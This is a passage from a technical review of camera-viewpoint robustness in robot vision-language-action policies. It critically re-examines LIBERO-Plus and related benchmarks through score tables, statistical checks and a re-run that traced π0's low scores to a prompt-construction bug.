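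*BridgeVLA* (2025) combines reconstruction with a pretrained vision-language model and was also tested on The Colosseum, where camera pose was one of 12 kinds of change. *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method builds a point cloud from calibrated cameras, draws it from the top, front and right, and has the model mark the gripper's next position in each drawing. A VLA of this kind still needs someone to measure the camera's pose.

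*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to The Colosseum, tests two policies on 28 tasks for one or two robot arms. Camera pose is one of 11 visual changes, and each combination of task and change gets 200 attempts, eight times as many as in the original. Both policies take 2D images. ACT is a small network trained from scratch, and π0.5 is a VLA from 2025.

Averaged over the visual changes, ACT lost about 29 points on both the one-arm and the two-arm tasks, while π0.5 lost 8 and 10. Morgan and colleagues suggest that pretraining and a larger image network explain the difference. But π0.5 also had fewer points to lose, because without any change it averaged 21.2% on the one-arm tasks and 12.6% on the two-arm tasks, against 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. The average losses also combine camera changes with changes to colours, textures, light and distractors, so they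 don't show that π0.5 copes better with a moved camera. The trials on a physical robot covered object size, colours, lighting and a missing instruction, but not camera pose.

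## LIBERO-Plus: ten models under seven kinds of change

Later work on VLAs often cites *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that camera moves are unusually damaging. The study tested ten models on the four LIBERO suites, changing one feature at a time. Its abstract reports that success fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes, and names camera viewpoint and the robot's starting pose as the worst of seven factors. The other five are lighting, background textures, image noise, object layout and the wording of the instruction.

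### Three ways of moving the camera

Only the third-person camera moves, and it does so in one of three ways:

- **Distance.** The camera slides along its viewing direction until it is 1.01 to 2.00 times as far from the centre of the scene.
- **Position on a sphere.** The camera orbits the scene, with changes in horizontal and vertical angle inside cones of 15° to 75°.
- **Orientation.** The camera stays where it is and turns by 2° to 10°.

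These changes range from a slight bump of the camera to a view from a different side of the table. For a camera 1 m from the scene, the smallest change in distance is 1 cm and the largest is 1 m, which halves the apparent size of objects at the centre. A 15° orbit moves the camera about 26 cm and a 75° orbit about 1.2 m, both farther than any displacement in The Colosseum or VLATest. The turns are less extreme and shift the image by roughly 9 to 48 pixels in the earlier example.

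In the supplement to the conference version, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), one sample image has a horizontal orbit of 8° and a vertical orbit of 15°, and another has a horizontal angle of 74°. The main text mentions changes to the field of view, but the detailed specification contains only the three pose changes, so the camera scores probably involve no change of lens.

### Scores for the ten models

Four of the models are closely related. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once and also takes a wrist image. The variant marked "w" has no wrist image, and the one marked "m" was trained on all four suites together instead of one at a time. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, using the successes and failures of its own attempts in the simulator. π0 and π0-fast share a vision-language model but generate actions differently. Nora, WorldVLA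 and UniVLA are separate VLAs from 2025.

| Model | Wrist image | Unshifted | Camera moved | Drop, camera | Drop, starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | No | 95.2% | 4.3% | 90.9 | 44.9 |
| Nora | No | 87.9% | 4.0% | 83.9 | 46.8 |
| WorldVLA | No | 79.1% | 0.3% | 78.8 | 48.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (w) | No | 95.3% | 16.8% | 78.5 | 51.6 |
| OpenVLA | No | 76.5% | 1.1% | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| π0 | Yes | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.4 | 87.6 |
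| OpenVLA-OFT (m) | Yes | 97.6% | 57.9% | 39.7 | 67.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | Yes | 97.5% | 58.3% | 39.2 | 60.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.4 | 59.9 |
| π0-fast | Yes | 85.5% | 66.4% | 19.1 | 60.7 |

The abstract's headline claim fits some of these models much better than others. Six of the ten start above 94%, but when the camera moves, three of them fall below 30% and the other three fall to close to 60%.

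The unshifted column may come from earlier publications. OpenVLA's 76.5%, for instance, matches the standard LIBERO average that *3D CAVLA* (2025) lists for it. If so, each drop is the difference between two separate runs, which could change it by a few points but not by 75.

### Camera pose ties with the robot's starting pose

Averaged over the ten models, changing the camera lowers scores by 62 points and changing the starting pose lowers them by 60. The difference between the two drops varies so much across models that its average has a standard error of about 10 points, so these results don't show which change is worse on average. Five models lose the most from the camera change, and the other five from the starting pose change.

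Camera pose is the worst factor for all five models that use only the third-person view, while the robot's starting pose is the worst for all five that also have a wrist image. Fei and colleagues state that OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA depend only on the third-person view, and they built the "w" variant to do so. The fifth is UniVLA, and *UniVLA* (2025) confirms that on LIBERO it takes only the third-person image and the instruction.

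| Change | Mean drop, all ten | Five without a wrist image | Five with a wrist image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | 62.1 | 81.5 | 42.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 52.9 | 67.2 |
| Image noise | 39.8 | 61.6 | 18.0 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 38.5 | 20.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 48.4 | 10.8 |
| Instruction wording | 25.3 | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Background | 23.1 | 34.2 | 11.9 |

The tie at the top therefore depends partly on which models were sampled. If seven of the ten models had used a wrist camera, starting pose would probably have ranked first, and if only three had, camera pose probably would have.

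The two groups differ in more than their cameras, but OpenVLA-OFT and its "w" variant, which has no wrist image, are close to a controlled comparison. OpenVLA-OFT loses 37 points when the camera moves, and the "w" variant loses 79. The "w" variant was also trained separately and jointly across suites, while the public OpenVLA-OFT weights have one version for each suite. Joint training is unlikely to explain the difference, because the "m" variant was also trained jointly, but with a wrist image, and lost only 40 points.

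The wrist-camera group also loses less under every other kind of change except a new starting pose, where it loses more. One possible reason is that changing the arm's initial joint angles also changes the wrist camera's viewpoint, giving it an unfamiliar view of the table, while the third-person camera sees the same table with the arm in a different place. OpenVLA-OFT loses 8 points more from a new starting pose than its variant without the wrist image, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

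π0 has a wrist image and still lost 78 points when the third-person camera moved, four times as many as π0-fast. Fei and colleagues don't explain the difference. They credit varied training data with making both models more robust, but π0's scores of 15.8% with the camera moved and 6.6% with a new starting pose are hard to square with that. (A 2026 re-run of the camera tests produced conflicting scores for some models.)

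Small drops at the lower end of the ranking do not necessarily mean that a policy copes well. Rewording the instruction did little damage, but OpenVLA-OFT had learned to respond to the scene and largely ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, the policy's success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they named a different object as the target, success fell almost to zero, and in nearly every failure they inspected, the robot carried out the original task.

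A related test changed the layout in two ways. Adding distractors made little difference to five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised positions, which would also leave them vulnerable to camera moves. In their examples of failure under camera changes, the robot misjudges where the target is.

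The order has already changed for newer models. A new starting pose, one of the two worst factors of 2025, has become manageable for at least some policies, while changes in camera pose have proved harder to handle. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop. After training on the official demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 96.2% of the tasks with a new starting pose, 6.5 percentage points more than the best competitor. The paper states that its method does not by itself resolve viewpoint shifts.

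### From 14,000 candidates to 10,030 tasks

LIBERO-Plus is also a benchmark for testing new models, and its scores differ from the ones above. Fei and colleagues began with the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and generated 500 altered versions per suite for each of the seven factors, or 2,000 per factor and 14,000 in total. They ran several models on these, removed the tasks that all or a large majority of the models solved, and balanced the rest across the subtypes of each factor. This left 10,030 tasks, 1,599 of them with a moved camera.

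The *LIBERO-Plus* code's instructions specify one attempt per task, compared with 50 in standard LIBERO. An overall camera score still averages about 1,600 attempts, so its standard error is at most 1.3 points, but the result on a single task could easily be due to chance.

Removing easy tasks should lower the scores, and should lower them most for the mildest factors, which have the most easy tasks to lose. That would make the factors look more alike. The means over the ten models went the other way for lighting and background:

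| Change | Tasks kept out of 2,000 | Mean success, first analysis | Mean success, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | 1,599 | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 30.5% | 26.6% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 50.8% | 49.1% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 60.9% | 58.5% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 61.0% | 67.1% |
| Instruction wording | 1,537 | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| Background | 1,076 | 67.5% | 71.6% |

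The lighting and background categories lost over 40% of their tasks, and all ten models then scored higher on both. Removing tasks that most models solve can't raise scores. The balancing step may have removed many hard tasks, but the paper doesn't say how many tasks were removed for each reason. The gap in mean success between moved cameras and changed lighting grew from about 33 points to 41, though the policies hadn't changed. The benchmark is therefore a poor basis for judging how much worse one factor is than another, and the first analysis is better for that.

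Comparing models on the same camera tasks is safer, and those results depend heavily on the suite. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88% of the Spatial camera tasks but only 39% of the Object and Long tasks. The "m" variant, which has the same architecture but was trained jointly, succeeded in 55% of the Spatial tasks and 70% of the Object tasks. Each suite has about 400 camera tasks, so differences of over 30 points are far larger than sampling error. How a policy was fine-tuned evidently affects which tasks it can still do after the camera moves, even when its overall camera score hardly changes (56.4% and 55.6% for these two).

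### Difficulty levels

The benchmark assigns each task a difficulty from 1 to 5 based on how many of four reference models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved it. All four models solved the tasks at level 1, three solved those at level 2, and so on up to level 5, which none solved. The levels don't measure the size of the shift, so a small turn of the camera can be rated harder than a large orbit.

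Fei and colleagues plot success against level and describe the horizontal axis as increasing intensity. Because of how the levels are defined, the four reference models' mean success has to fall from 100% at level 1 to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at the next four levels, whatever the factor. Level-3 camera and lighting tasks are therefore equally hard for these models, so comparing factors at a given level can't show which is more harmful. The other models' curves show only whether the same tasks are hard for them.

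The choice of reference models also affects the camera levels. UniVLA, which has no wrist image, solved only 1.8% of the benchmark's camera tasks. If the levels came from the same runs as that figure, at most 29 of the 1,599 camera tasks can be at level 1. Replacing UniVLA with another wrist-camera model would move many camera tasks to easier levels, even with the same images.

### Whether the shifts are modest

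The conference version, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), still uses the word "modest" in its abstract, which doesn't suit a 75° camera orbit. After a move that large, the image shows other sides of the objects, and few people would expect a policy trained from a single camera pose to work. If most of the performance loss came from such extreme views, the study would be little help in predicting the effect of a bumped or badly remounted camera.

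The low scores of the policies without a wrist image suggest that small shifts did serious harm too. If the 2,000 camera candidates were split evenly between the three movements, and the sizes were spread evenly over each range, about 67 tasks would move the camera back by 11% or less and about 83 would turn it by 3° or less, making roughly 150 mild shifts. OpenVLA solved about 22 camera tasks, WorldVLA 6 and UniVLA 86. Even if all these successes came from the mild shifts, OpenVLA would have solved about 15% of them and UniVLA 57%, well below their normal 76.5% and 95.2%. This is only a rough check because the real spread of sizes is unpublished.

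That argument doesn't work for OpenVLA-OFT, whose 59.7% could combine near-perfect results on small shifts with total failure on large ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that orbits didn't cause all the failures. In a separate experiment on combined changes, Fei and colleagues used only orbits as the camera change, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of 2,000 attempts. If the orbits covered the same range as before, success on the other two movements must have been about as low, although one of them never turns the camera by more than 10°. The published scores don't separate distance from orientation, so we don't know which did more harm.

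The seven factors have no common unit, which is a harder problem for the ranking. A 40° orbit can't be equated with a particular change in light colour, blur or joint angle, so the order depends on the ranges chosen, as in the earlier suites. Even the size of the change in the robot's starting pose, the factor closest to the camera in the ranking, is unclear. The specification gives 0.1 to 0.5 without a unit, while the sample images carry labels between 3.2 and 3.6, described as the norm of the change in joint angles. Changing all seven joints by 0.5 would give a norm of only about 1.3.

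A small test on a physical robot, described in the 2026 supplement, produced a different order from the simulation. A policy tried to pick up cookies under three levels of each change, and the percentages are consistent with five attempts per level. Success was 66.7% without changes. It fell by 40 points when the camera moved and by the same amount with a new background, which had been the mildest factor in simulation. A new starting pose lowered it by 27 points, less than every other factor except instruction wording. With 15 attempts per factor, the standard error of each score is about 12 points. The real-robot order is therefore no more certain than the simulated one, but the simulated order remains unconfirmed on hardware.

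The lack of a unit matters less for other uses of the data. All ten models faced the same range of camera changes, so no conversion between factors is needed to compare OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist image, or to show that several policies with near-perfect LIBERO scores almost always fail when the camera moves.

LIBERO-Plus neither bases its ranges on how large each change usually is in real use nor plots success against measured size, and a ranking would need one of these to have practical meaning. *LIBERO-X*, a later benchmark by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also argues that existing tests don't capture complex shifts adequately, and proposes a protocol with progressive difficulty levels.

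### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues concluded that pairs of changes compound for OpenVLA-OFT, whereas Xie and colleagues had concluded from Factor World that pairs mostly do not. Fei and colleagues tested six kinds of change alone and in all fifteen pairs, with 2,000 attempts per condition. They left out instruction wording because it has little effect on the policy's behavior.

Their measure is a covariance. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives the share of successes that occurred in each condition. The covariance between the two changes, computed from these shares, simplifies to

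$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

It is zero when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the full-compounding case from the discussion of Factor World. A negative value means the combination is worse than full compounding.

The table below compares the measured rates with the two simple predictions for the pairs that include the camera. The rate was 57.3% with only the camera shifted, and the predictions use 97.1% as the unshifted rate.

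| Camera orbit combined with | Other change alone | Expected without compounding | Expected with full compounding | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 85.8% | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Lighting | 82.1% | 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Object layout | 71.8% | 57.3% | 42.3% | 36.0% |
| Image noise | 71.5% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39.1% | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

Each measured rate is below both predictions. The project page for *LIBERO-Plus* describes the damage as multiplicative, but it is slightly worse. The other ten pairs follow the same pattern. In a chi-squared test, the covariance differs significantly from zero at the 5% level for twelve of the fifteen pairs, including all five with the camera.

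A new background alone removed about 12% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes, but when the camera had already been moved, it removed about 34% of the remaining successes. This may be because the policy relies more on its wrist image when the third-person view is unfamiliar, and a new table surface changes the wrist image too. Fei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

LIBERO-Plus includes maps of OpenVLA-OFT's attention in one example. The model attended less to the gripper after a camera change, and not at all after a camera change combined with a new starting pose. Attention maps are weak evidence of what drives an action, and one example can't establish a pattern.

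The Factor World measure is weak when single changes are mild, but the conflict may also come from differences in training. Xie and colleagues trained their policies on varied scenes, whereas OpenVLA-OFT learned each LIBERO task from one camera pose in an almost constant scene. For a policy trained like OpenVLA-OFT, testing one factor at a time underestimates the loss when several change at once.

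## A 2026 re-run of the LIBERO-Plus camera tests

For *HOMEWARD*, Lyu and colleagues re-ran all 1,599 LIBERO-Plus camera tasks. They tested three policies from the original study (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and OpenVLA) and added π0.5. They used the published LIBERO weights, kept frozen, and gave each policy one attempt per task. The work is a preprint, and all the tests were in simulation. AI coding tools wrote most of the evaluation code under the team's direction, but the set-up passed at least one outside check, in which two of the frozen policies scored within 1.3 points of another group's published results on that group's camera tests.

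| Policy | Training pose, 400 attempts | Camera moved, original study | Camera moved, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | – | 76.5% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 13.8% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA | 75.2% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

By these figures, moving the camera lowers scores by 32 points for OpenVLA-OFT, 20 for π0.5, about 25 for π0 and 72 for OpenVLA. These drops are probably somewhat too large, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that most models solved. OpenVLA-OFT and OpenVLA did slightly better than in the original study, and π0 did 54 points better, which puts it about level with the related π0-fast (65.1% in the original).

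### The prompt behind π0's low score

Nearly all of that gap comes from the instruction. LIBERO-Plus records each alteration in the name of the task's file, and its released evaluation program builds the instruction from that name. The policy therefore receives a string such as "view 0 0 100 2 352 initstate 0" after the words of the task. π0 succeeded in 14.8% of the camera tasks when Lyu and colleagues used these prompts, and in 68.0% when they used the plain LIBERO instruction. The added string lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 4 points and π0.5's by only 7.

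With the file-name prompts, the re-run scores for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT (14.8% and 58.2%) are within two points of the original scores, so the original runs almost certainly used those prompts too. Other possible causes had effects too small to explain the original scores. Switching the simulator from GPU to software rendering changed the frozen π0's score by at most 3 points on any suite, and the π0 runs averaged 67.7% across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

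It is unknown why the stray text hurts π0 so much, since π0-fast uses the same vision-language model and apparently handled the same prompts. One result suggests that the text also does this damage when the camera hasn't moved, but this is not certain. The "initstate" field in the example suggests that the starting-pose tasks have similar file names, and π0 originally solved only 6.0% of those tasks. Lyu and colleagues later tested π0 on 400 starting-pose tasks in which the camera was also moved. These should be harder, but π0 solved 36.2% of them.

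This affects the ranking of changes in LIBERO-Plus. Replacing π0's original camera score with 68% lowers the mean drop for camera changes from 62 points to about 57 across all ten models, and from 43 to about 32 across the five with a wrist image. If the prompt also lowered π0's starting-pose score, correcting that score would reduce the mean drop for starting-pose changes too. Camera and starting-pose changes were already tied, and the correction doesn't separate them.

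A related fault turned up in LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark derived from LIBERO. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), LIBERO-PRO's released code also takes the instruction from the file name. The policy received the original instruction while the simulator scored it on a changed task. The maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

Faulty scores can persist because new papers often copy baselines from older ones. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) copies published LIBERO-Plus results without re-running them, and *PINT* (2026) also takes the overall scores of competing policies from their original reports. There seems to be no second independent re-run of π0 on the camera tasks yet.

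### Difficulty levels and the size of the shifts

Success falls steeply across the benchmark's five difficulty levels:

| Frozen policy | Level 1 (199 tasks) | Level 5 (487 tasks) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.5% | 22.0% | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 55.6% | 41.9 |
| π0 | 90.5% | 48.3% | 42.2 |

OpenVLA succeeded in only 10.6% of the tasks even at level 1. The levels, which Lyu and colleagues call severity levels, reflect the results of four reference models. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 were among those four, so part of their decline follows from how the levels were defined. π0.5 was not used to define them, so its 42-point decline shows that tasks the older models failed tend to be hard for a newer one too.

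The definition of the levels doesn't fit the published scores. Given UniVLA's score, at most 29 camera tasks could be at level 1, but 199 are. The counts at the five levels imply 2,754 total successes by the four models, but their published scores add up to about 2,190. The levels must come from other runs or a different rule.

Level 1 also includes many large camera shifts. Lyu and colleagues estimated each shift with VGGT, a network that infers camera poses and depth from ordinary images, with a median error of about 1° and 5 cm. At level 1, the median rotation was 13.8° and the median translation was 28% of the scene's depth, or 28 cm for a scene 1 m away. The middle 80% of level-1 tasks had rotations from 0.9° to 41° and translations from 1% to 56% of the depth. Across the whole camera set, only about a quarter of the shifts were below both 15° and 30% of the depth.

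Just 35 of the 1,599 tasks had shifts below both 5° and 10%. The policies' success on them varied widely:

| Frozen policy | Successes in 35 small-shift tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 33 (94.3%) |
| π0 | 21 (60.0%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15 (42.9%) |
| OpenVLA | 7 (20.0%) |

These results suggest that large orbits don't cause all of OpenVLA-OFT's failures. But the small shifts left in the benchmark are unusually hard, because the filter removed the ones that most models handled. The standard error is also large, at about 8 points for 35 attempts. When the camera was placed at random without such filtering, shifts within the smallest of three radii did much less harm. OpenVLA-OFT solved 87% of attempts on the Long suite, compared with 91% from the training pose.

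The type of camera movement also matters. In 53 tasks of the Object suite, the camera only moved straight back, to between 1.5 and 2 times its training distance. π0.5 solved all 53, π0 solved 21 and OpenVLA-OFT solved 3. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports success rates of 1.1%, 13.2% and 45.7% in the three camera categories C1, C2 and C3, again for a policy trained only on the normal view. If these labels match those of LIBERO-Plus, they stand for distance, orbit and turning in place, so that policy did worst when the distance changed. However, the camera turns by at most 10°, while its distance can double, so these scores compare a small change with a potentially very large one.

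### Results by suite

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 3.2% |
| Object | 45.7% | 93.2% | 84.6% | 2.0% |
| Goal | 79.7% | 84.3% | 65.2% | 8.1% |
| Long | 35.3% | 52.7% | 44.9% | 1.2% |

All four policies did worst on Long, as expected if each movement is slightly off and a long task has more movements to get wrong. The order of the other suites varies by policy. OpenVLA-OFT is the best of the four on Spatial but trails π0.5 by 48 points on Object. The original study also found a low Object score for OpenVLA-OFT, about 39%, so this weakness isn't unique to the re-run. An average over all suites hides most of these differences, and a study that used only Spatial would make OpenVLA-OFT look almost unaffected by a moved camera.

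### Random placement, a changed lens and drift

Lyu and colleagues also tested the frozen policies on three camera changes outside LIBERO-Plus. In the random placement test, the camera moved to a random point within a sphere around its training position, turned back roughly towards the workspace and rolled by a random amount. The lens test kept the camera in place and changed the field of view from 45° to either 35°, which enlarges the image by about 30%, or 55°, which shrinks it by about 20%. In the drift test, the camera started in its training pose and moved to a new pose around the workspace over the first 120 control steps (6 seconds).

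| Test | Attempts | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pose | 400 | 94.8% | 96.8% | 92.5% | 75.2% |
| Random placement | 1,200 | 83.8% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 30.5% |
| Changed lens | 800 | 82.4% | 82.4% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Drift | 1,200 | 58.1% | 67.5% | 50.3% | 11.4% |

On average, random camera placement had a fairly mild effect on the three policies with a wrist image. However, OpenVLA-OFT's success on Long fell from 87% at the smallest radius to 72% and 43% at the next two. In the drift test, the camera ended at a 10° orbit in a third of the attempts, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each succeeded in 85% of those. In the remaining attempts, which had larger orbits, the success rates calculated from the pooled figures were about 45% for OpenVLA-OFT and 59% for π0.5.

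The lens and drift results can't be compared directly with the first row because those tests used reworded instructions, while the training-pose and random-placement tests used the standard ones. In the original LIBERO-Plus results, rewording alone brought π0 down to 58.8% and OpenVLA to 23.0%, so it could account for much of the apparent lens effect.

When Lyu and colleagues corrected the image in the lens test but left the reworded instruction unchanged, success rose by 6 points for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, 13 for π0 and 29 for OpenVLA. At least that much of each policy's loss therefore came from the image. In the drift test, the same kind of correction recovered 14 or 15 points for each policy except OpenVLA, which gained almost nothing.

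### Redrawing the image from the training pose

A policy could fail after a viewpoint shift because the new image lacks information it needs, or because the network misinterprets information that is there. To distinguish these causes, Lyu and colleagues used oracle re-rendering, which redraws the moved camera's image from the training pose before passing it to the policy. The simulator supplies the camera poses and the exact depth of every pixel, which together determine where each point would appear from the training pose. The method uses a reference image to fill in areas the moved camera did not capture. The training camera took this image with the objects in a slightly different arrangement.

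The table shows success rates on two suites for each kind of third-person image. The flat warp is the single-plane homography computed from the true camera poses. The last column adds a drawing of the robot's arm in its current position.

| Frozen policy and suite | Training camera | Moved camera | Flat warp | Oracle re-rendering | Oracle with arm drawn in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98.0% | 79.7% | 70.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
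| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 91.0% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.0% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 88.7% | 97.1% |
| π0.5, Long | 91.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| π0, Goal | 95.0% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 89.7% | 95.8% |
| π0, Long | 84.0% | 44.9% | 41.5% | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 74.0% | 8.1% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 52.7% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 56.0% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 15.0% | 25.1% |

Oracle re-rendering raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal from 79.7% to 90.4%, and on the hardest Goal tasks from 35.5% to 82.9%. The weights were the same, so the policy could still do the tasks, and most of the failure must come from how the network interprets an image from an unfamiliar camera pose.

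The flat warp made three policies worse on Goal and made no clear difference to them on Long. OpenVLA improved slightly on both suites, from a very low start. Correct camera poses therefore aren't enough, and the warp also needs the right depth for objects that stand above the table.

The arm seems to be the most important of these. Adding a drawing of the arm in its current position to the flat warp raised π0.5's score on Long from 51.3% to 78.5%. Re-rendering with VGGT's estimated depth instead of the exact values tore the thin arm into scattered pieces, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 then did worse on Goal than with no correction. Adding the drawing of the arm reversed this. The 2023 patch-blurring tests also showed that small LIBERO policies depended strongly on the robot's arm, so this dependence seems to carry over to much larger models.

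### How much the policies need the live third-person image

Another control in *HOMEWARD* complicates the diagnosis. The policy received the old reference image with the current arm drawn on it, and nothing from the moved camera. The objects in that image were therefore slightly out of place and never moved during the attempt, although the wrist camera still worked normally.

| Third-person image, all 1,599 camera tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA |
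|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live image from the moved camera | 62.5% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Old reference image with the current arm | 52.8% | 82.7% | 87.0% | 8.2% |
| Oracle re-rendering with the current arm | 90.2% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 49.7% |

π0 and π0.5 did better with an outdated picture from the right pose than with a live one from the wrong pose. For these two, the moved camera's image was doing active harm, and simply replacing it with something familiar gained 19 and 6 points. That weakens one reading of the re-rendering result. π0's improvement from 68.0% to 92.4% doesn't prove that it needed the live object positions that re-rendering restores, because most of the gain came without them. OpenVLA-OFT does seem to need them, since it lost 10 points with the outdated picture and gained 28 with the re-rendered one.

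The wrist camera is probably why an outdated picture can suffice. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) tested how much the wrist camera contributes to Cosmos Policy, which also uses both cameras, with 1,200 attempts per condition on camera-shift tasks. The policy succeeded in 80.5% of attempts with both images, 66.6% with the third-person image blacked out, and 0.2% with the wrist image blacked out. The moved camera's view still helped Cosmos Policy a little, but did not help π0. A version of Cosmos Policy with only the third-person camera lost 67 points under the shifts, while the version with both cameras lost 19.

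In an earlier, similar test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the third-person image while keeping the camera in its normal pose. Three of the models they tested still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. A LIBERO-Plus camera score for a policy with a wrist image therefore partly measures how well the policy manages without a usable third-person view. OpenVLA has only the third-person view, which would explain why it almost always fails when the camera moves.

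### The size of the first step

Lyu and colleagues also looked at the first motion each policy planned. After a viewpoint shift, its direction was off by only 1° to 4°, but its size was off by 17% to 28%. Oracle re-rendering reduced the error in size to between 3% and 10%. For a 10 cm movement, a 4° error in direction puts the gripper 0.7 cm to one side, while a 28% error in size puts it 2.8 cm short of the intended position or past it.

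This rules out the simple explanation that a policy converts pixels to positions using the old camera extrinsics. If it did, a 10° camera rotation would shift the estimated position of an object 1 m away by 18 cm, and for a target 30 cm from the gripper, the first motion could be about 30° off. The observed errors are far smaller, although many of the shifts exceed 10°. The policies may largely remember which way each task begins and use the third-person image mainly to judge how far to go. Nobody has tested this directly, but such memorisation would fit the earlier finding that LIBERO-trained models memorise positions.

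The step-size error also doesn't explain by itself why attempts fail. Three of the four policies replan every eight control steps. If each plan covered 80% of the remaining distance in the right direction, the gripper would have 20% of the distance left after one plan, 4% after two and under 1% after three. Something else must also go wrong, such as the gripper closing too early or an error that grows as the arm nears the object. The published measurement covers only the first motion, so it can't show which.

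### The repair method and a failure it leaves open

HOMEWARD re-renders the scene from the training camera's pose without needing exact depth or the moved camera's pose as input. It uses VGGT to estimate both from the live image and one reference image, redraws the scene, and then draws the arm's moving parts from the joint readings. With the policies' weights frozen, success on the camera tasks rose to 77.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, 95.1% for π0.5, 91.2% for π0 and 26.4% for OpenVLA.

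The repair barely helped OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, raising its success rate from 45.7% to 50.3%. With exact depth and camera poses it reached 94.9%, so small errors in the estimated geometry caused the problem. For most Object tasks, those errors were no larger than on the other suites, and the other two policies with a wrist image reached 94% and 96% on the Object suite. On the level-1 Object tasks, the repair lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 88.9% to 66.7%.

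In one failed attempt, the estimated camera pose was within 0.4° and 1.7 cm of the true one. The repaired image differed from the training view by an average of 7.0 grey levels out of 255, about the same as the oracle image's 7.4. The policy succeeded with both the oracle image and the uncorrected one. Lyu and colleagues point to a faint second copy of the arm and some blurring of small objects in the repaired image, but they don't establish why this set of weights is so sensitive to these flaws.

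## AnyCamVLA: moving the wrist camera and the third-person camera

The LIBERO tests described so far moved only the third-person camera. A wrist camera can also shift, for instance if its bracket slips or somebody remounts it after a repair. Because this camera moves with the arm, a viewpoint shift here means a change in where it sits on the hand. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved each camera separately, and they report in the introduction that a 3 cm shift of the wrist camera can halve the success rate.

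AnyCamVLA doesn't give the policy, task, number of attempts or direction of the shift behind that claim. The result probably comes from simulation, because the trials on a physical robot had no wrist camera and took both images from a fixed stereo camera. The closest result in the paper is a simulated test of π0.5 on the Long suite, where the smallest of three wrist shifts cut success by slightly more than half, from 92.4% to 40.8%. But those shifts combined slides along two axes with a tilt, so a 3 cm slide alone may not have caused the whole loss.

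### Three centimetres at close range

A small movement of the wrist camera changes its image a lot because the camera is so close to the objects. In the earlier example, a 3 cm slide shifted an object 1 m away by 8 pixels, and the shift is inversely proportional to distance. At 15 cm, a plausible distance just before a grasp, the shift is 54 pixels, nearly a quarter of the image width. At 5 cm it is 162 pixels, which moves an object at the centre of the image out of the frame. The earlier 10° orbit of a third-person camera shifted objects near the centre of the scene by only about 8 to 12 pixels.

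A larger pixel shift doesn't always cause a larger error in the robot's movement. If a policy converts pixels to positions using the old camera pose and the correct depth, the object appears 3 cm out of place at either distance. The two cameras' errors differ more when the policy steers by the gap between gripper and object in the image. For the third-person camera, that gap barely changed, and the error was 3 mm. If the wrist camera is 10 cm from the fingertips and 15 cm from the object, the slide shifts the fingertips by 81 pixels and the object by 54. The gap therefore changes by 27 pixels, or 1.5 cm at the object's distance.

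This error shrinks to zero as the fingertips reach the object's depth, so a policy that steered only by the gap could still correct itself on the way down. A policy that relied on the object's position in the frame would be unable to correct itself, and a 3 cm error near the end of a reach is enough to miss a small object.

### What the wrist tests found

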